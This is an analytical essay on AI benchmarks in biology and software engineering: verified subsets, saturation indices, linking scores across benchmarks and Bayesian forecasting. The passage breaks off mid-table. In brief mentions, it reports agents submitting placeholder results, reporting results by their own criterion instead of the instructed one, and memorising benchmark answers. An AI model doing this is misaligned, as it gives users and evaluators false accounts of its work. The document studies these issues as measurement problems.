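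This is a good reason to leave unchecked tasks out of the main score, but a builder can check a task without solving it from scratch. Anthropic required each question's author to submit a notebook showing that the signal was present in the data. It also based answers on known facts about the samples, such as which gene the experimenters had disabled, rather than on another scientist's conclusions. For GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI sent 82 of the 129 questions to outside experts, who judged whether the answer was identifiable and the methods were appropriate. These checks let a builder keep tasks that its reviewers can't solve. They are weaker evidence than an independent solution, though, and Anthropic concedes that it can't tell an impossible task from an extremely difficult one until someone solves it.

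Passes on hard tasks are also less repeatable. Of the problems Opus 4.6 solved at least once in five attempts, it solved 86% of the human-solvable ones four or five times, compared with 44% of the hard ones. Anthropic preserves this information by publishing results for the two groups separately. A forecaster can use the verified, human-solvable group to track progress on work that experts can do, and the hard group as a noisier sign of progress beyond that.

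### BioMysteryBench loses nine problems

Anthropic revised BioMysteryBench between June and July 2026. It removed three human-solvable problems and six hard ones in response to outside feedback, leaving 73 and 17. Because it published scores for two models before and after, the effect is visible:

| Model and set | June | July | Highest score that removal alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, human-solvable | 83.9% | 89.0% | 87.3% |
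| Opus 4.8, human-solvable | 80.4% | 88.5% | 83.7% |
| Mythos 5, hard | 46.1% | 46.5% | 62.4% |
| Opus 4.8, hard | 40.0% | 42.4% | 54.1% |

The last column assumes that the models had failed every removed problem in every run. On the human-solvable set, both scores rose by more than this column shows, so something besides the removal must have changed. Anthropic's July description of the test lists a file editor among the tools, which its June description did not. Corrected answers, a different grader or variation between runs could also have contributed.

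Removing six problems, a quarter of the hard set, barely changed the scores. If nothing else had changed, Mythos 5 would have passed about 45% of the removed problems and Opus 4.8 about 33%, not far below their pass rates on the problems that stayed. That would mean the removed problems were not simply impossible, though the models may have passed them for the wrong reasons. Alternatively, the other changes may have hidden the effect of removing them.

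### BixBench-Verified-50 and its corrected answers

Phylo, which sells the AI research product Biomni Lab, went further than LatchBio by rewriting tasks as well as removing them. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) opens by noting that the best agent got only about half of BixBench's questions right, even though users found such agents helpful in daily work. When Phylo examined the failures, it found some real gaps in the agents' biological knowledge, but also ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys.

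One question did not specify whether "benign" genetic variants included those labeled "likely benign". Others did not specify the statistical method for finding groups of related genes, or the answer format. In some reference analyses, the analyst had run DESeq2, a program for comparing gene activity, on data that were already normalized. In others, the analyst had left out samples for unstated reasons or used a different file from the one named in the question.

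Phylo sampled questions from the full benchmark, discarded some of the problematic ones and repaired others with help from domain experts. It deliberately left some details for a competent expert to fill in. According to Phylo's *BixBench-Verified-50*, the final set has 50 questions, 17 of them revised. A public file lists every change and the reason for it.

Phylo then ran the same four agents on the new set:

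| Agent | Full BixBench | Verified 50 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
| OpenAI's agent software with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

These rises are two to three times as large as SpatialBench's. Revising 17 questions could add at most 34 points, if an agent went from failing all of them to passing all of them, so the revisions can't fully explain the two largest rises. The other 33 questions must also have been easier for these agents than the full benchmark, either because Phylo removed bad questions or because it happened to draw an easy sample.

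The ranking stayed the same on the verified subset, but Biomni Lab's lead over Claude Code grew from 12.7 points to 23.4. Phylo owns Biomni Lab and chose the questions, so the wider lead deserves some suspicion. Phylo also began its search for faulty questions with answers that had been marked wrong. A search limited to those answers can find answer keys that reject good answers, but it will miss keys that accept bad ones. The public list of changes is a safeguard because competitors can check whether the revisions were fair.

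Competitors found problems that Phylo had missed. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports that on each of three questions, the company's agent gave the same "wrong" answer in all five attempts. One question came with a file of bacterial gene variants produced with a setting for organisms with two copies of each chromosome. Bacteria usually have one, so using the file led to the wrong answer. The other two concerned how much cells depend on a gene. In the source data, a more negative number means greater dependence, but the answer key used the opposite convention. After Mirror Physics clarified the questions, its agent answered all three correctly.

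K-Dense, another company testing its own product, lost a point for answering 5.831 instead of the stored 5.81 because the grader required an exact text match. It also missed two of the three questions that Mirror Physics criticized.

These faults did not set a firm limit on scores. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly, so it must have passed at least two of the three faulty ones. As with the tasks LatchBio dropped, an agent can still pass a faulty question by making the choice the question's author intended.

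### SWE-bench Verified, the checked set that failed a later check

The best-known verified subset comes from software engineering, and its history is a warning for people using the newer biology sets. In SWE-bench, a model must fix a bug reported in a real software project, and hidden tests check the fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

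By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

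| Fault | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand specific details of the code and reject other working fixes | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one case, the hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, but the problem doesn't mention that name. In another, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The problem describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

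The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, but they did not cap scores at 83.6%. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a wiki article drawing on Anthropic's system card, lists a score of 95.5% for Fable 5, a later model. Even if Fable 5 passed every other problem, it must also have passed about 60 of the faulty ones. If all 82 had been impossible, the slowdown near 80% would have looked like a limit of the test rather than the models.

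Memorization is one possible explanation. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the problem didn't mention, along with the software version that introduced it. However, *Section 6* reports that Mythos Preview's gains on SWE-bench remained when Anthropic filtered out problems the model might have memorized. Better models may also be better at guessing what a hidden test requires, and some of the faults may be less serious than the auditors thought.

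OpenAI's original reviewers judged whether problems were fair, whereas LatchBio's experts had to produce passing answers. LatchBio's method protects better against impossible tasks, because at least one person has solved each task. It doesn't protect against leaked answers, and it can still miss hidden requirements that an expert met by luck. As with CORE-Bench, many of the remaining faults became obvious only when models failed on little else. Builders therefore need to recheck a verified subset as scores rise.

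### Joining scores from before and after the cut

Comparing an old score on the full set with a new score on the subset creates a false jump. On SpatialBench, Opus 5's July score is 20.1 points above Opus 4.7's May score, but adding the average effect of the cut to the older score reduces the gain to 8.5 points.

Adjusting by the average is only a stopgap, because the effect of the cut differs between models. On BixBench, it ranged from 23 to 37 points. On SpatialBench, a model that passed 80% of the kept tasks and 60% of the dropped ones would gain only 5.5 points. An adjustment based on May's models could therefore be wrong for much stronger ones.

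Rescoring the old models solves this. The right method depends on what the builder changed:

- If the builder only removed tasks, nobody needs to run the old models again. An analyst can take their results for each task, discard the dropped tasks and recalculate the average.
- If the builder rewrote tasks or corrected answers, the old models' existing answers may be enough where only the key changed, but they need new runs where the question changed. The 33 questions that Phylo left alone could serve as a partial link.
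- If the tools or graders also changed, the tester should run several old models, both weak and strong, under the new conditions.

Anthropic's revision of BioMysteryBench shows the benefit of rescoring. Opus 5's July score is 6.2 points higher than Mythos 5's June score on the human-solvable set, but only 1.1 points higher than Mythos 5's rescored result.

An outside tester can go further and rerun everything. Vals AI ran 30 models three times each in a single harness for *BioMysteryBench* (2026). The scores of OpenAI's successive Sol models rose steadily, from 71.1% to 74.8% to 79.6%, with no change in benchmark version between them. However, Vals AI counts refusals as failures, so a change in a model's safeguards could look like a change in ability.

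The alternative is to leave the faulty tasks in. Anthropic did this with Toolathlon, a test of office and web tools, even though it considers roughly a quarter of the 108 tasks impossible as published. This keeps new scores comparable with earlier ones, but it lowers the highest achievable score to about 75% and makes progress look smaller. Opus 4.7 scored 59.3% and Fable 5 scored 61.7%, which would be about 79% and 82% of the tasks that can be passed.

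## What does it mean when a scientific benchmark is saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. If Anthropic is right that a quarter of Toolathlon's tasks are impossible, Toolathlon would saturate by a score of about 75%. Benchmark builders sometimes predict what saturation would mean for science, and models have now improved enough on two biology benchmarks to compare those predictions with what happened.

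### Saturation, perfect scores and human parity

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tied at about 57% on SpatialBench in May 2026, but later models did better even after adjusting for the change of tasks, so the benchmark had only stagnated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the highest achievable score.

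A near-perfect score doesn't always mean a benchmark is saturated. With 10,000 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between models scoring 98% and 99% is about 0.3 points, so the benchmark can still rank them. On SpatialBench Verified, which has 115 tasks, a one-point difference is about one task, too small to rank them reliably.

Matching human experts is a separate milestone from saturating a benchmark. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as virology experts on a text-only virology test, so the experts must have scored 50% or less, which left plenty of room above them. On BioMysteryBench, Anthropic found that current models matched the human experts and that the newest ones also solved many problems the experts could not. A human score also depends on how the benchmark's builder collected it. On SpatialBench,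 for example, the experts were rushed.

### An index based on the top five scores

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the expected noise:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

index = e^(−R²)

The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. The effective number of tasks, m, is the square root of the actual number, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the analysis.

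Five Anthropic models scored between 56.2% and 61.9% on scBench's 195 tasks. Treating them as the top five gives an m of 14, an R of 0.31 and an index of 0.91, which falls in the "very high" category. Yet the best of these models fails more than a third of its runs. The index uses the highest observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

The categories also depend heavily on the choice of m. If m is the full 195 tasks, scBench's index drops to 0.27, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change, only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for declaring any one of them saturated.

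They applied it to 60 widely used text-based benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. Fourteen of those were at 0.9 or above. They also looked for properties that went along with saturation:

| Property | Finding | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those over five | The trend was not statistically significant by itself |
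| Number of tasks | Larger benchmarks were less saturated | The formula produces part of this link |
| Private test questions | No clear difference from public ones | Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference from multiple choice | |
| Expert-written tasks | Less saturated than other benchmarks of similar age | The groups differed in age, which makes comparison harder |
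| Known faults | More saturated | These benchmarks were 21 months older on average |

When Akhtar and colleagues analyzed benchmark properties together, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent links to saturation. The link with the number of tasks is partly arithmetic, because the saturation index is calculated using that number. If scBench had 10,000 tasks and the same five scores, its index would fall from 0.91 to 0.51. The correlation therefore adds little to the statistical case for writing more tasks.

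The result on private questions matters for biology because LatchBio keeps most of its tasks private. Four benchmarks are enough to make it unsafe to assume that a private benchmark will stay useful for longer, but too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

### BixBench, from 17% to "mostly saturated"

FutureHouse released BixBench in March 2025. It contains 296 questions about 53 real analyses supplied by bioinformaticians. A language model drafted the questions from the analysis code, and human analysts approved, edited or rejected them.

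In the first BixBench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 9%. Even when the agents had to pick one answer from a list, they did only slightly better than chance. Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Announcing BixBench* that saturation would mean "a major breakthrough in AI development for scientific research".

In 2026, Liu, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI described BixBench as "mostly saturated" in *LifeSciBench*, which introduced a harder test, but they gave no BixBench score to support this. The description fits Phylo's cleaned 50-question version better than the full set. Agents have nearly solved the cleaned version, but the best agent Phylo tested on the full set got only about half the questions right.

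### BixBench3 asks for a whole study

BixBench3, the successor, appeared in August 2026. In its 20 tasks, agents rebuild published studies from raw data. One task concerns a worm that lacks the gene TCER-1. The agent analyzes two kinds of RNA data separately, then combines them to find coordinated changes in gene regulation.

The 20 tasks require 138 output files, and a program compares each one with the published version. For a table of gene activity, it multiplies three measures: how well the genes match, how well the samples match and how closely the numbers agree. The passing score is 0.8, so a file that scores 0.9 on all three measures fails with 0.73.

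Koch based the 0.8 threshold on experts' ratings of 25 files. The files they considered faithful to the original finding scored 0.80 on average. Some acceptable files probably fall below a cutoff set at that average, so the benchmark may understate what agents can do.

GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 0.48, followed by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 0.47. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, and Opus 4.8 both scored 0.46. The fifth-best model scored at least about 0.44, which gives a saturation index of at least 0.98. From the day it appeared, BixBench3 therefore separated the best models poorly, even though they failed to reproduce half of the outputs. By October, Edison Scientific listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 0.523 and Opus 5.5 at 0.502. With 20 tasks, a rise of about 4 points is hard to distinguish from noise.

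Cost makes it difficult to add more tasks. An attempt cost $43 on average, and the most expensive cost $525. At the average, one pass through the benchmark costs about $860 per model, and running 200 such tasks three times each would cost about $26,000. Spending more on an attempt did not reliably raise its score.

When scores are this close, models can still differ in cost and time. Kimi K3 cost about 58% less than others with similar scores. On LabBench, Reilly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 tied at about 41%, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35.

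Models struggled most with large datasets on BixBench3. They averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data and 0.10 on those with more than 100. Performance varied less regularly with the length of the analysis. Agents reproduced 30% of the files made directly from raw data, 44% of those made one step later and 24% of those made after that. If errors simply accumulated, the files made directly from raw data should have had the highest pass rate.

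Koch also had GPT-5.5 review each attempt and label what went wrong. Stopping early and repeating the same failed action were about twice as common among the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts as among all attempts. Of the 65 best attempts, only one stopped early and none kept repeating a failed action. Other weak attempts had software problems or submitted placeholder results. Opus 5 scored only 0.41 overall, partly because it formatted files incorrectly on three tasks.

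Many of these failures involve managing a long job more than understanding biology. A harness that caught loops and checked file formats might raise the score sharply without a new model. Better file handling would not fix everything, though. *OmicsBench* tested 12 models on 97 study-length tasks, and none came close to saturating it. The agents' most common error was choosing which results to report by their own criterion instead of the one in the instructions.

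### Did the breakthrough happen?

The makers' prediction came true in a limited sense. In March 2025, the best agent failed five out of six BixBench questions. By August 2026, according to Koch, agents could carry out many analyses of that kind in sequence. This is a large advance in AI for scientific research.

But the original BixBench announcement also described fully autonomous bioinformatics research as out of reach, and that has not been achieved even though the benchmark is nearly saturated. BixBench3 doesn't test for it either, because it gives the agent the research question and the methods. On LifeSciBench, which also tests experimental design and scientific judgment, the best model Liu and colleagues tested passed 36.1% of the 750 tasks, and 171 tasks were not passed by any model.

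Rodriques and colleagues didn't say what score would count as saturation or what result outside the benchmark would count as a breakthrough, so their prediction can't be tested precisely. It would have been more useful to forecasters if they had named a consequence, such as laboratories accepting an agent's analysis without having a bioinformatician redo it.

### LAB-Bench and its harder successor

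FutureHouse had made a similar prediction in 2024 about the Cloning Scenarios, a set of multiple-choice questions in LAB-Bench about joining pieces of DNA. It argued in *LAB-Bench* that an AI system with high accuracy on these questions would probably be a useful assistant to molecular biologists. At the time, nearly all models did far worse than people.

Models have since passed the human score on the Cloning Scenarios, although Laurent warns that the human comparison had limitations. The new version, in LABBench2, asks for a complete cloning protocol, and a program tests the protocol by simulating its result. Laurent now describes the original questions as covering a narrow aspect of each scenario. The prediction could still be right, because an assistant can be useful without designing whole protocols. But on both LAB-Bench and BixBench, the developers attached great importance to a high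 score when models were far from reaching it, then built a broader test as models got closer.

LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, and the same models scored 26 to 46 points lower on it than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Because the models were the same, the drop reflects changes in the test. Laurent lists greater difficulty among the goals of the new version, and most of its questions are no longer multiple choice. That change alone can lower a score. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores 62.5% on average, but 50% without the options.

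Many tasks also require the agent to find its own sources. For questions about scientific figures, LABBench2 has one version that supplies the figure, one that supplies the whole paper and one that supplies neither. Scores were highest with the figure, lower with the paper and lowest with neither. Models could read figures well when given them, so much of the drop came from having to find them.

### Why a new benchmark starts low

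Tasks that every model passes can't help rank models, so builders have good reason to discard them. Some go further and choose tasks that current models fail, or rewrite tasks to make them harder for those models. Reilly and colleagues reworked any LabBench task that a test agent solved trivially. For BioBench-Hard, LatchBio took the hardest tasks from its existing benchmarks. If LatchBio judged difficulty by how often current agents failed, those agents were bound to score low on the new benchmark.

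Part of such a low score is bad luck, which won't repeat. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate tasks, and a model has an 80% chance of passing each task in one half and a 20% chance in the other. The builder runs the model once and keeps the 500 or so tasks it fails, so its score on those tasks is zero. If the builder ran the model on them again, it would pass about 160, or 32%, without having improved.

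Running the model three times and keeping only the tasks it failed every time would remove most of the easier tasks. The model would still pass about 21% of the remaining tasks on its next run.

Selection also targets the particular weaknesses of the models used to choose the tasks. Nadgir and colleagues' results for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench show how strong this effect can be. The model passed 32 of 39 tasks in each of two harnesses, but its results differed on 12 tasks, so six of its seven failures in each harness were tasks it passed in the other. On a "hard" benchmark made from its seven failures in the first harness, the model would score 0% in that harness and 86% in the second, although it did equally well in both overall.

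An early rise in BioBench-Hard scores is therefore partly expected. Rerunning the older models on the final tasks would remove the effect of luck from the starting score, but not the advantage of a new model that happens to have different weaknesses from the older ones. The fairest early comparison would be between two models that weren't used to choose the tasks.

A low starting score can have other causes. Koch chose studies for BixBench3 based on whether their data and results were available, and ran models on the tasks to find faults in the prompts, data and grading. The starting score of 48% is probably due more to the length of the work than to choosing tasks that current models fail.

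### Putting old and new scores on one scale

A saturated benchmark and its harder replacement can both hide steady progress. The table applies the educational-testing model introduced earlier to two benchmarks. Ability rises by one unit with each release. Every task has difficulty 0 on the old benchmark and difficulty 5 on the new one.

| Release | Ability | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
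| 1 | 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 73% |

Progress seems to end after the third release on the old benchmark and to begin there on the new one. A tester who switched benchmarks between the third and fourth releases would report a drop in scores from 95% to 27%, even though ability kept rising at the same rate.

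Models that have taken both tests can link the scores. In this simple model, the odds of passing, meaning passes divided by failures, differ between the two benchmarks by a constant factor:

odds on old benchmark = k × odds on new benchmark

Suppose one model scores 80% on the old benchmark and 40% on the new one. Its odds are 4 and 2/3, so k is 6. A later model takes only the new benchmark and scores 70%, or odds of 7/3. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 14 on the old benchmark, or a score of about 93%. A tester can add a third benchmark in the same way if some models have taken both the second and the third.

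The linking models need scores well away from 0% and 100%. An agent using GPT-5.5 answered 49 of 50 questions correctly on the cleaned BixBench, while GPT-5.5 scored about 0.44 on BixBench3. Even if the harnesses and scoring rules had matched, these scores would be a poor basis for linking the two benchmarks. One fewer correct answer on BixBench would have roughly halved the odds of a correct answer, from 49:1 to 24:1, and one more would have made them infinite.

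Comparing LAB-Bench with LABBench2 is more useful because Laurent compared the same models on both, but the drop in score from the first to the second varied from 26 to 46 points. For a model starting at 80%, those drops would imply k values of 3.4 and 7.8. The tests also measure somewhat different skills, since one model may be good at reading figures and another at finding them. A separate scale for each kind of task would be safer than one for the whole benchmark.

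Models that the builder used to choose hard tasks also make poor links, unless the builder reruns them on the new benchmark. Their original failures make the benchmark look harder than it is, which inflates k and overstates every later model's ability. The best time to build the link is before the old benchmark saturates, when several models still have middling scores on it and the builder can run them on both benchmarks in the same harness.

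## How far should a stall or a jump move a probability?

A jump or a stall is evidence about the future only if it is more likely in one possible future than in another. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, turns that comparison into a new forecast. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

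The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, a higher ratio raises it and a lower ratio lowers it.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster gives a 20% chance that agents will handle complete single-cell studies by a set date, so the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A tester is about to run a new model on a single-cell benchmark, and the forecaster thinks the score has a 50% chance of jumping if progress is fast enough to meet the date, and a 25% chance if it isn't.

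If the score jumps, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.25, or 2. The odds double to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

Suppose the tester also switched to a new harness, and the switch had a 40% chance of causing a jump regardless of the model. The chance of a jump rises to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.70 if progress is fast, and to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55 if it isn't. The ratio of the two falls to 1.27.

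| Result | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, same harness | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 33% |
| Jump, new harness | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 24% |
| Stall, same harness | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 14% |
| Stall, new harness | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 14% |

Assuming the new harness can only help, it makes a jump less informative but leaves the likelihood ratio for a stall unchanged. If the harness might suit the new model badly, as CORE-Agent did with Opus 4.5, a stall is weaker evidence too.

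The chances of 50% and 25% are judgments, but a forecaster can check them against experience. Together with the 20% prior, they imply a 30% chance of a jump at any one release. Three of the eleven score changes compared earlier with their margins of error were large enough to count as jumps, which is roughly consistent with 30%.

A second stall would lower the forecast from 14% to 10%, and a third would lower it to 7%, but only if each stall were separate evidence. If a single missing skill caused all three, the later stalls would lower the forecast much less.

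### Counting the same progress twice

The same problem arises when several benchmarks jump together, as when Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 on six LatchBio benchmarks. A generally better model tends to do better on all six, so the gains are partly the same piece of evidence. A forecaster who gave each gain a likelihood ratio of 2 would count that shared evidence repeatedly, multiplying the odds by 64 and raising a 20% forecast to 94%.

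To avoid counting general progress twice, the forecaster should ask how likely the narrow jump was given what they already knew about that progress. Suppose a rise in general ability has raised the invented forecast from 20% to 33%. After such a rise, a jump in single-cell analysis might have an 80% chance if progress is fast enough to meet the date and a 70% chance if it isn't. The ratio of those chances is 1.14, which raises the forecast only from 33% to 36%. Using the original ratio of 2 again would raise it from 33% to 50%.

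There is good evidence that scores share a common factor. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then choose the values that best fit the published scores:

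score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the educational testing model introduced earlier, with a slope that lets some benchmarks separate AI models more sharply than others. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

Changing a test's subject makes little difference to how models rank. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.997 between the ranking on college biology questions and the general ranking.

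Other analyses differ on how much of the variance in benchmark scores the common factor explains. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) cites a study of 591 models in which one factor explained 85% of the variance across 12 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half in the newer data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

There is less evidence about agents doing research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can study the internal workings of language models, and reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between its scores and a general index. But that comparison covers only four models, so a random ordering would match the index at least as well one time in six.

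These correlations also overstate how closely scores move together from one release to the next. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from very different years raises the correlation, since almost any benchmark would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a general index predicted 77% of the variation in a group of economic benchmarks, but that those benchmarks mostly measured a general factor that rose with release date. A new model could easily improve on one from a few months earlier on one benchmark and not another.

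### What a narrow benchmark adds

A narrow score is most informative when it differs from what general progress would predict. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made such a prediction on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra forecast that the top ECI value would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, and used the index's fitted curves to estimate that a model at 169 would score about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems.

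A forecaster could do the same for scBench once enough models have both an ECI value and an scBench score. If the index predicted 60% for a new model and it scored 62%, the forecaster would learn almost nothing from the result. A score of 75% would need another explanation, such as specialist training, a corrected mistake or leaked answers.

How much these differences matter depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once.

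In the deep world, general progress would improve single-cell analysis without much special effort. In the contingent world, biology scores could stall while the general index kept rising, because developers had stopped paying for training in biology. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent view. After it removed the general factor, the main remaining difference was between Anthropic's models and others. Anthropic's models were better at agent tasks than their general ability predicted, and worse at vision and advanced math.

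Several other studies also find that a single number doesn't fully capture a model's performance. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers of more than 4,000 open models and found that a general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers somewhat better than a general factor alone.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaced the single index with four abilities and predicted left-out scores much better. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge, but only about level with skilled generalists on long agent tasks. Completing a single-cell study requires both, so a high score on science questions is a poor guide to whether an agent could do it. The four-way split is uncertain because only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score.

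AI agents' abilities can differ widely even within one field. In *DISCERN* (2026), a test of scientific work by AI agents, the average score in statistical genetics was 77.4 for finding stretches of DNA associated with a disease, but 32.8 for connecting predicted gene activity with disease. A general index would hide that gap, and a study that needed both analyses could fail at the second.

A narrow benchmark can also look distinctive only because it is noisy. *BenchScope* (2026) suggests that a new benchmark adds independent information only if its correlation with every existing one is below 0.7. But *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) notes that measurement error can make a benchmark hard to predict from others. SpatialBench-Long has only 24 tasks, so its scores would correlate imperfectly with a general index even if both measured the same ability. A forecaster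 should check whether a gap between the two persists on new tasks before treating it as evidence of a separate skill.

### Do stalls deserve less weight than jumps?

A jump that survives the checks for noise, harness changes, leaked answers and faulty graders proves that at least one agent can do the tasks. A stall shows only that the agents didn't do them under the test conditions, since a poor harness, one missing skill or a delay in releasing a stronger model could each explain it.

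Each of these explanations makes a stall more likely even when progress is fast, which moves the likelihood ratio toward 1. Suppose the harness in the invented example had a 60% chance of hiding any improvement. The chance of a stall would then be 0.80 if progress was fast and 0.90 if it wasn't. The ratio would be 0.89, and the stall would lower the forecast from 20% to 18% instead of 14%.

FrontierMath shows how quickly a low score can become outdated. The best score was about 2% when Cotra made predictions on December 13, 2024. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The benchmark was less than two months old, so there had been little time for a trend to appear.

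The absence of success is more informative when many people have tried. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year an AI agent would probably be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but probably not a wedding for 100. By August neither had clearly happened, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra thought agents might already be capable of the party if anyone spent enough money and effort on the setup. Success with the wedding would be commercially valuable and hard to miss, so Cotra took its absence as a sign that agents lacked the necessary reliability and judgment.

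A forecaster can't ignore stalls altogether, however. If a jump would raise the forecast, its absence has to lower it, or the forecast would drift upward whatever happened. In the original example, a jump adds 13 points and a stall takes away 6, but the forecaster expects a stall 70% of the time. The average of the possible new forecasts is still the old one:

0.30 × 33.3% + 0.70 × 14.3% = 20%

Some stalls arguably deserve more weight, because repeated failures on valid tasks may reveal a real bottleneck. In *NatureBench* (2026), coding agents try to match the best results reported in papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Their overall success rate ranged from 60.0% in relational reasoning to 17.9% in biomedical modeling, with cellular data at 35.5%. All ten agents did poorly in broadly the same fields, which would be unlikely if the cause were a fault in one model or a badly chosen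 setting.

The May stall on SpatialBench supports the same argument, because models from two companies made the same mistakes and a human expert had passed many of the tasks that GPT-5.5 failed. Weak elicitation could still have contributed, because the models may have been able to apply the right method even though they didn't.

A shared failure is strong evidence that current agents have a problem, but weaker evidence about how long the problem will last. By September, for example, Fable 5.1 had avoided one of the May mistakes on a similar task. A real bottleneck should therefore lower a three-month forecast much more than a three-year forecast. It should also count for more if it persists across several releases, developers and harnesses.

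How far a result should move a probability also depends on the hypothesis. A jump on short tasks shows that an agent can do those tasks, but not that it can finish a whole study. If a study depends on ten steps and agents reliably fail one of them, improvement on the other nine has little effect on whether they can finish it. A forecaster estimating whether agents can complete studies should therefore give more weight to a persistent failure at a necessary step than to a rise in the average score.

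### How well have forecasters done?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, but most of their largest errors were underestimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with records of unusually accurate predictions). *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups gave low probabilities to the benchmark results that followed.

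A later survey asked 421 people for predictions about the end of 2025, and their median forecasts were much closer, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reviews AI 2027, a more aggressive forecast that describes a scenario of very rapid progress.

The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on its regular expert panel. They concern METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take.

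| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | Experts gave the outcomes 21–44%, superforecasters 7–20% | The outcomes occurred | Too slow |
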